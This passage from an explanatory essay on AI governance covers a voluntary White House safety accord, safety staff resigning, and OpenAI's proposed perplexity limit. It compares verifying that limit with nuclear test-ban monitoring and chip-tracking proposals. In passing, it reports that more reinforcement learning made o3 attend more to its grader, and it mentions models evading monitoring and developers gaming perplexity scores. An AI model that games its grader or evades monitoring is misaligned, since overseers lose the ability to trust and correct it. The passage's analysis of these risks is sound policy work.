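The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law but includes no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The terms cover more than technology. An outside auditor could have found the monitoring gap that two OpenAI employees had warned about, and would have reported it to a board committee instead of to the executives responsible for the release schedule. Accident researchers recommend this kind of organisational reform, but it leaves the pressure to meet the schedule in place.

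Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Gan adds that they don't have to publish the audit results, and that the accord sets no limit on speed. Without such a limit, each developer in Gan's model still gains just as much by speeding up, so the accord can't slow the race.

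That conclusion follows from the model's assumption that audits can affect only safety research. A real audit might also delay a release if it found a serious fault and the board insisted on a repair. How often that happens will depend on how willing directors are to lose a few weeks to a competitor.

Supporters see the accord as a way to earn trust. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

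A better defence, suggested by the race models, is that no major developer falls behind by paying for controls if they all pay for the same ones. A shared minimum would also stop rivals from gaining ground by cutting safety below it. But each company would need to know that the others were keeping their promises, and it can't learn that from private audits. The accord also does not cover Chinese developers, so American companies can still cite foreign competition as a reason to hurry.

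Even some signatories think it falls short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing down the most advanced AI, called it only "a start". Going further might also create legal problems. Gan notes that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement to slow down would probably raise more.

Voluntary controls could crowd out legislation, and Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation the official American response to a run of alarming failures. The lack of federal legislation since then isn't evidence that the accord displaced any, because Trump had opposed new safety rules before anyone signed it. Campaigning has continued too. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The accord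 could still do harm later if politicians cite it as a reason to reject a binding law.

### Should safety staff leave?

Some employees decided they could no longer reduce the danger from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

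On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged others to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The case for leaving is that safety staff make a company look more responsible than it is, which helps it attract customers, investors and recruits. Their work may also make its products easier to sell. And the two employees who raised warnings with OpenAI's executives had no power to stop a test.

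People who leave an AI company can still have influence. After Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, his AI Futures Project supplied the main inputs for Gan's model. Former employees can also speak more freely to journalists and lawmakers, though their knowledge of a company's newest models soon goes out of date.

People who stay can study those models before the public sees them, and they may be the first to notice problems. If they leave, their replacements may be less careful. Someone can also believe the danger is serious and still choose to stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk.

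As a rough estimate based on Gan's scenario, a mass departure that made safety research a quarter less productive would raise the chance of catastrophe in a race from 75% to 89%. Suppose the departures also created a chance, where there would otherwise be none, of a common rule that delayed development by up to a year. If the rule still lowered the risk to 47% despite the less productive research, leaving would reduce the overall risk only if the rule had more than a one-in-three chance of being adopted. The threshold would be higher in practice, because delay achieves less when safety research is less productive, but lower if the people who left continued their research elsewhere and the companies used the results.

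A single resignation would change these figures very little, because the company can usually hire a replacement. An employee who acts on Bengio's appeal alone therefore faces the same difficulty as a developer who slows down alone. The employee gives up a salary and inside access to little effect, but a large group leaving together could force the company to change its plans.

The choice to stay or leave probably also depends on the job. Someone who mainly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use is doing ordinary product work, and safety would suffer little if they left. But a person who looks for hidden aims in unreleased models, or who has the authority to stop a test, is harder to replace and has a good reason to stay as long as the company acts on what they find.

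## Limits on AI capability: measurement and verification

In Gan's model, a common rule on speed reduces the danger far more than extra safety research during a race, but the White House accord sets no limit on speed. Developers or governments that wanted a limit would have to agree on what to measure and how to detect cheating, which is called verification. Both tasks require technical work to support a political agreement, as the missile treaties did. Diplomats and scientists have faced the same problem with nuclear tests since the 1950s.

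### How seismologists detect a nuclear test

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on nearby islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Other countries could easily detect open-air tests because the wind carried the fallout to them. Rock traps most of the radioactivity from an underground test, so other countries would have to recognise the test by the shaking it caused and distinguish it from thousands of earthquakes a year.

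An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Both send fast waves through the Earth and slower ones along its surface, but when their fast waves are equally strong, an explosion's surface waves are much weaker than an earthquake's. Depth also helps tell them apart, since nobody can dig a test shaft 30 kilometres down.

In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and proposed a network of about 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests as small as five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Within months, new data from Nevada showed that they had overestimated what the network could detect. The American physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Edward Teller used this as an argument against a test ban, which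 he also opposed for other reasons.

The US government responded by paying for far more seismology, including about 120 standard stations around the world, whose records also helped to confirm that continents move. In 1966 American scientists tested muffling in a Mississippi salt dome and found that it made the waves about 70 times smaller. For a test in hard rock, the seismic magnitude is roughly

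magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A one-kiloton test has a seismic magnitude of about 4.4. Each whole step in magnitude is a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so muffling the blast in a cavity, which shrinks the waves 70-fold, lowers the magnitude by log₁₀70, or 1.85, to 2.6. The global monitoring network reliably detects magnitudes down to about 3.5 in most of the northern hemisphere. It would detect an ordinary test of a tenth of a kiloton, but could miss a muffled one-kiloton test. To keep the test hidden, the tester would also have to dig a cavity about 50 metres across without being detected by satellite and stop any radioactive gas from leaking out.

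### The partial ban and the comprehensive one

Because instruments could not identify every underground event, the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering up to three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought inspectors would be spies, and President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, a ban that each could check from outside the others' territory.

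Technology seems to have limited the treaty, which banned the tests its members could detect and allowed those they could not. But whether to allow three or seven inspection visits was not a scientific question, and weapons designers on both sides wanted to keep testing. Both sides went on testing underground, where about three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 tests have taken place. The arms race therefore continued, as critics of technical fixes would expect, although the fallout that had caused the original outcry fell sharply.

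Better measurement later settled a dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves from an explosion than the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada tests could make a Soviet test look two or three times its real size. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the 1974 treaty took effect in 1990.

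The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions everywhere. About 300 of its monitoring stations now operate, recording ground vibrations, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They detected all six of North Korea's tests, even the first in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

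When the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, opponents said that small tests might escape detection and that the United States might need to test its ageing weapons. Detection has improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. Other countries' objections have little to do with detection. India complained that the treaty would let the nuclear powers keep arsenals they had perfected by testing. Pakistan is waiting for India to sign, and China is waiting for the United States to ratify.

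Very small nuclear tests still cause disputes. In February 2026 American officials accused China of muffling a test in June 2020, which China denied. The monitoring network had recorded nothing that could be identified as a nuclear explosion. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a test since 1998 that was large enough for the network to detect reliably.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

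AI developers have only recently begun to discuss what they would measure. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed a measure called perplexity and published OpenAI's scores, although this showed competitors where the company stood. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in control while companies continue to build smarter AI.

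The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set this limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

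Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the model gave the four words in a passage probabilities of 50%, 10%, 20% and 1%. Their product is 0.0001, and the fourth root of that is 0.1. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 10, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. A perfect prediction would score 1, so lower is better. A limit would forbid models with scores below a certain number. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

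Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, so developers' perplexity scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models both give the word "seismology" a probability of 1%. A model that treats the word as one token scores 100, while a model that splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 10% scores 10. Developers also test on different texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this problem is manageable because an outside body could test every company on the same texts and measure the loss per character instead of per token.

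### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss would be a poor limit by itself.

His first objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one number.

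| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. OpenAI's record supports Kaplan over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. It would restrict more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

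Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model's score worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because the formula would divide by zero, but it could still be very capable. A developer could cheat more subtly by training a model with a perplexity of 10 to give one word in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. Its perplexity would rise to about 12, although it predicted the other 99 words as well as before. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and briefly retraining the model to see whether its score recovered.

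The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. The experiments on o3 give this worry some support, since more reinforcement learning made the model more attentive to its grader. This would be a clear example of a technical barrier making another route to the same danger more attractive.

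Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on AI capability. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's worth of progress would take about two years under a limit, or 1.3 to 2.9 years across the range. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve, because companies would put more effort into other methods. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

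A developer could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused knowledge could leak to rivals, or let a company catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed or broken. They would therefore like to limit research on pretraining methods too. Even without this addition, they favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable outside body enforces it, because it would gain time and give developers a standard to improve.

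They also consider whether a limit on perplexity would crowd out better limits. They think the benefit of setting any real standard would probably outweigh this effect, but they offer no evidence on either point. The replies so far are some evidence against crowding out, since a competitor responded to Pachocki's proposal within two weeks by publishing its data and suggesting broader measures. Kaplan wants to track a model's abilities after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies.

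### What a measurement cannot settle

An agreed test can show whether a developer has passed a limit, but people still have to decide where the limit should be. Similarly, seismologists could tell negotiators whether a nuclear test had exceeded 150 kilotons, but not whether 150 was the right number. Nobody knows at what perplexity people lose the ability to monitor a model, and Pachocki himself lists the gap between perplexity and practical tests of danger as a weakness. Even if this were known, people would disagree about how much risk to accept in return for new medicines or military strength.

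Someone also needs the authority to stop a developer, since an alarm alone did not stop OpenAI's test in June 2026. A limit agreed between companies has the same weakness if each company judges its own compliance. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but that statement does not specify which authority an auditor should contact.

A limit would also hold back some developers more than others. One set just beyond today's best model would stop the leader first, while the others continued until they caught up. The developers would then be nearly level when the limit was lifted, which is dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. A limit that allowed only the leader to continue would be safer in that model, but the leader's rivals would have little reason to sign. India had a similar complaint about the test ban, which would have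 preserved an advantage that other countries already held.

Publishing measurements can help or harm, depending on whether developers have agreed to slow down. In the same race model, telling developers where they stand can make them more reckless. But Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Both results are plausible, because racing rivals use the information to judge how much safety they can give up, while rivals who have agreed to slow down use it to check that nobody is cheating.

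### Checking an agreement between countries

Auditors can read a company's training code if the company lets them in. Governments that distrust each other need evidence that is harder to fake, and most verification proposals start with computing power. AI chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Nearly all of these chips depend on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Governments could record each new chip at the factory and then check where it went, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

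The table lists the main methods. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, concluded that governments could eventually combine several largely independent methods, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them. Much of the necessary technology still has to be built and tested.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
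| Registering chips | Who controls how much computing power | Possible now for new chips | Chips already sold or smuggled, and secret production |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where the large data centres are | In use | What the chips are computing, and smaller sites |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Software exists, but few owners have to use it | Chips that owners disconnect or tamper with |
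| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer described the run truthfully | Small research demonstrations | Undeclared runs, and the protection of trade secrets |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers | Mostly research designs | Tampering, and training that resembles ordinary use |

A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because nothing travels faster than light. If a chip answers a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Such a check would help against smuggling, which is already common. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

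To let inspectors check a training run, the developer would save copies of the model at regular points, along with the training data. Inspectors would pick a stretch at random, repeat the training from one saved copy, and see whether they got the next saved copy. Checking a sample can be enough. If a hidden project used 1% of the registered chips and inspectors examined 500 chips at random, the chance of missing it would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But this works only for registered chips, because inspectors can't sample unregistered ones.

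As training methods improve, AI projects become easier to hide. Suppose a country wants to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations. An H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in practice, so training would take three months on about 32,000 of them. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 45 megawatts, less than a twentieth of what the largest AI data centres use. If better methods cut the number of calculations by a factor of ten, 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts would be enough, and the building would look like many ordinary data centres from above.

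California's law on frontier AI has a threshold that lawmakers chose to capture the most powerful systems, but it already misses some of them. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced. Kaplan adds that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for many experiments besides the final training run. Counting all of a country's chips would therefore remain useful after a limit on single runs had stopped working.

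Reinforcement learning, which perplexity fails to measure, is also among the hardest kinds of training to detect from outside. The model spends much of this stage producing answers for a grader, and on a monitoring device, this looks much like answering customers.

Stricter rules could close some of these gaps, but they would intrude on far more people. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, written for MIRI, would require governments to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit in a single cabinet. Universities, hospitals and small companies own groups of that size. Governments would need much more public support to inspect all of these sites than to inspect a few dozen giant data centres.

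### Technology or political will

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are not negotiating limits on AI. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement included no way to verify compliance. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, but nobody has tested whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

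Britain is seeking an agreement through a broader forum, the G20, which includes both the United States and China. On 30 November 2026, the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The outline contains no limit on capability, which makes the compact easier to sign but leaves little for inspectors to measure.

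Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September. If the law waits for an international agreement that is never reached, a diplomatic effort will have displaced a domestic one. One political project can crowd out another, just as critics usually expect technical fixes to crowd out politics.

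Lack of political will seems to be a bigger obstacle to a modest agreement than the limits of verification technology. The United States and China could start declaring their largest data centres and registering new chips using existing methods, but neither has agreed to do so. They could also begin with a high limit and wide margins, so that small measurement errors would not matter. The comprehensive test ban shows that governments can still decline to ratify a treaty after decades of good detection. Lack of will also seems to be the bigger obstacle between companies, since Altman and Brockman could have named an auditor and a first limit without any new technology.

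The missing technology matters more for a strict limit. A government that expects its rival to cheat undetected has good reason to refuse an agreement, however much it wants one, and no current method can reliably find a few thousand unregistered chips. Negotiators in that position may ban only the activities they can detect, as they did in the partial test ban of 1963. A similar AI agreement might cover giant data centres while developers moved to smaller ones. Detection would depend partly on whether anyone had put a monitor in the right place, as it did with the illegal CFC-11 emissions.

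The technical and political constraints also affect each other. American leaders paid for better seismology because they were negotiating a nuclear test ban, and opponents of the ban cited the remaining gaps in detection as a reason to reject it. Research on verifying AI limits would remove that excuse, and the methods could be ready if a serious accident changed governments' minds. But research would be a poor substitute for negotiation. Counting chips works best while training still needs enormous data centres, so governments that wait for perfect monitoring may find it harder to achieve.
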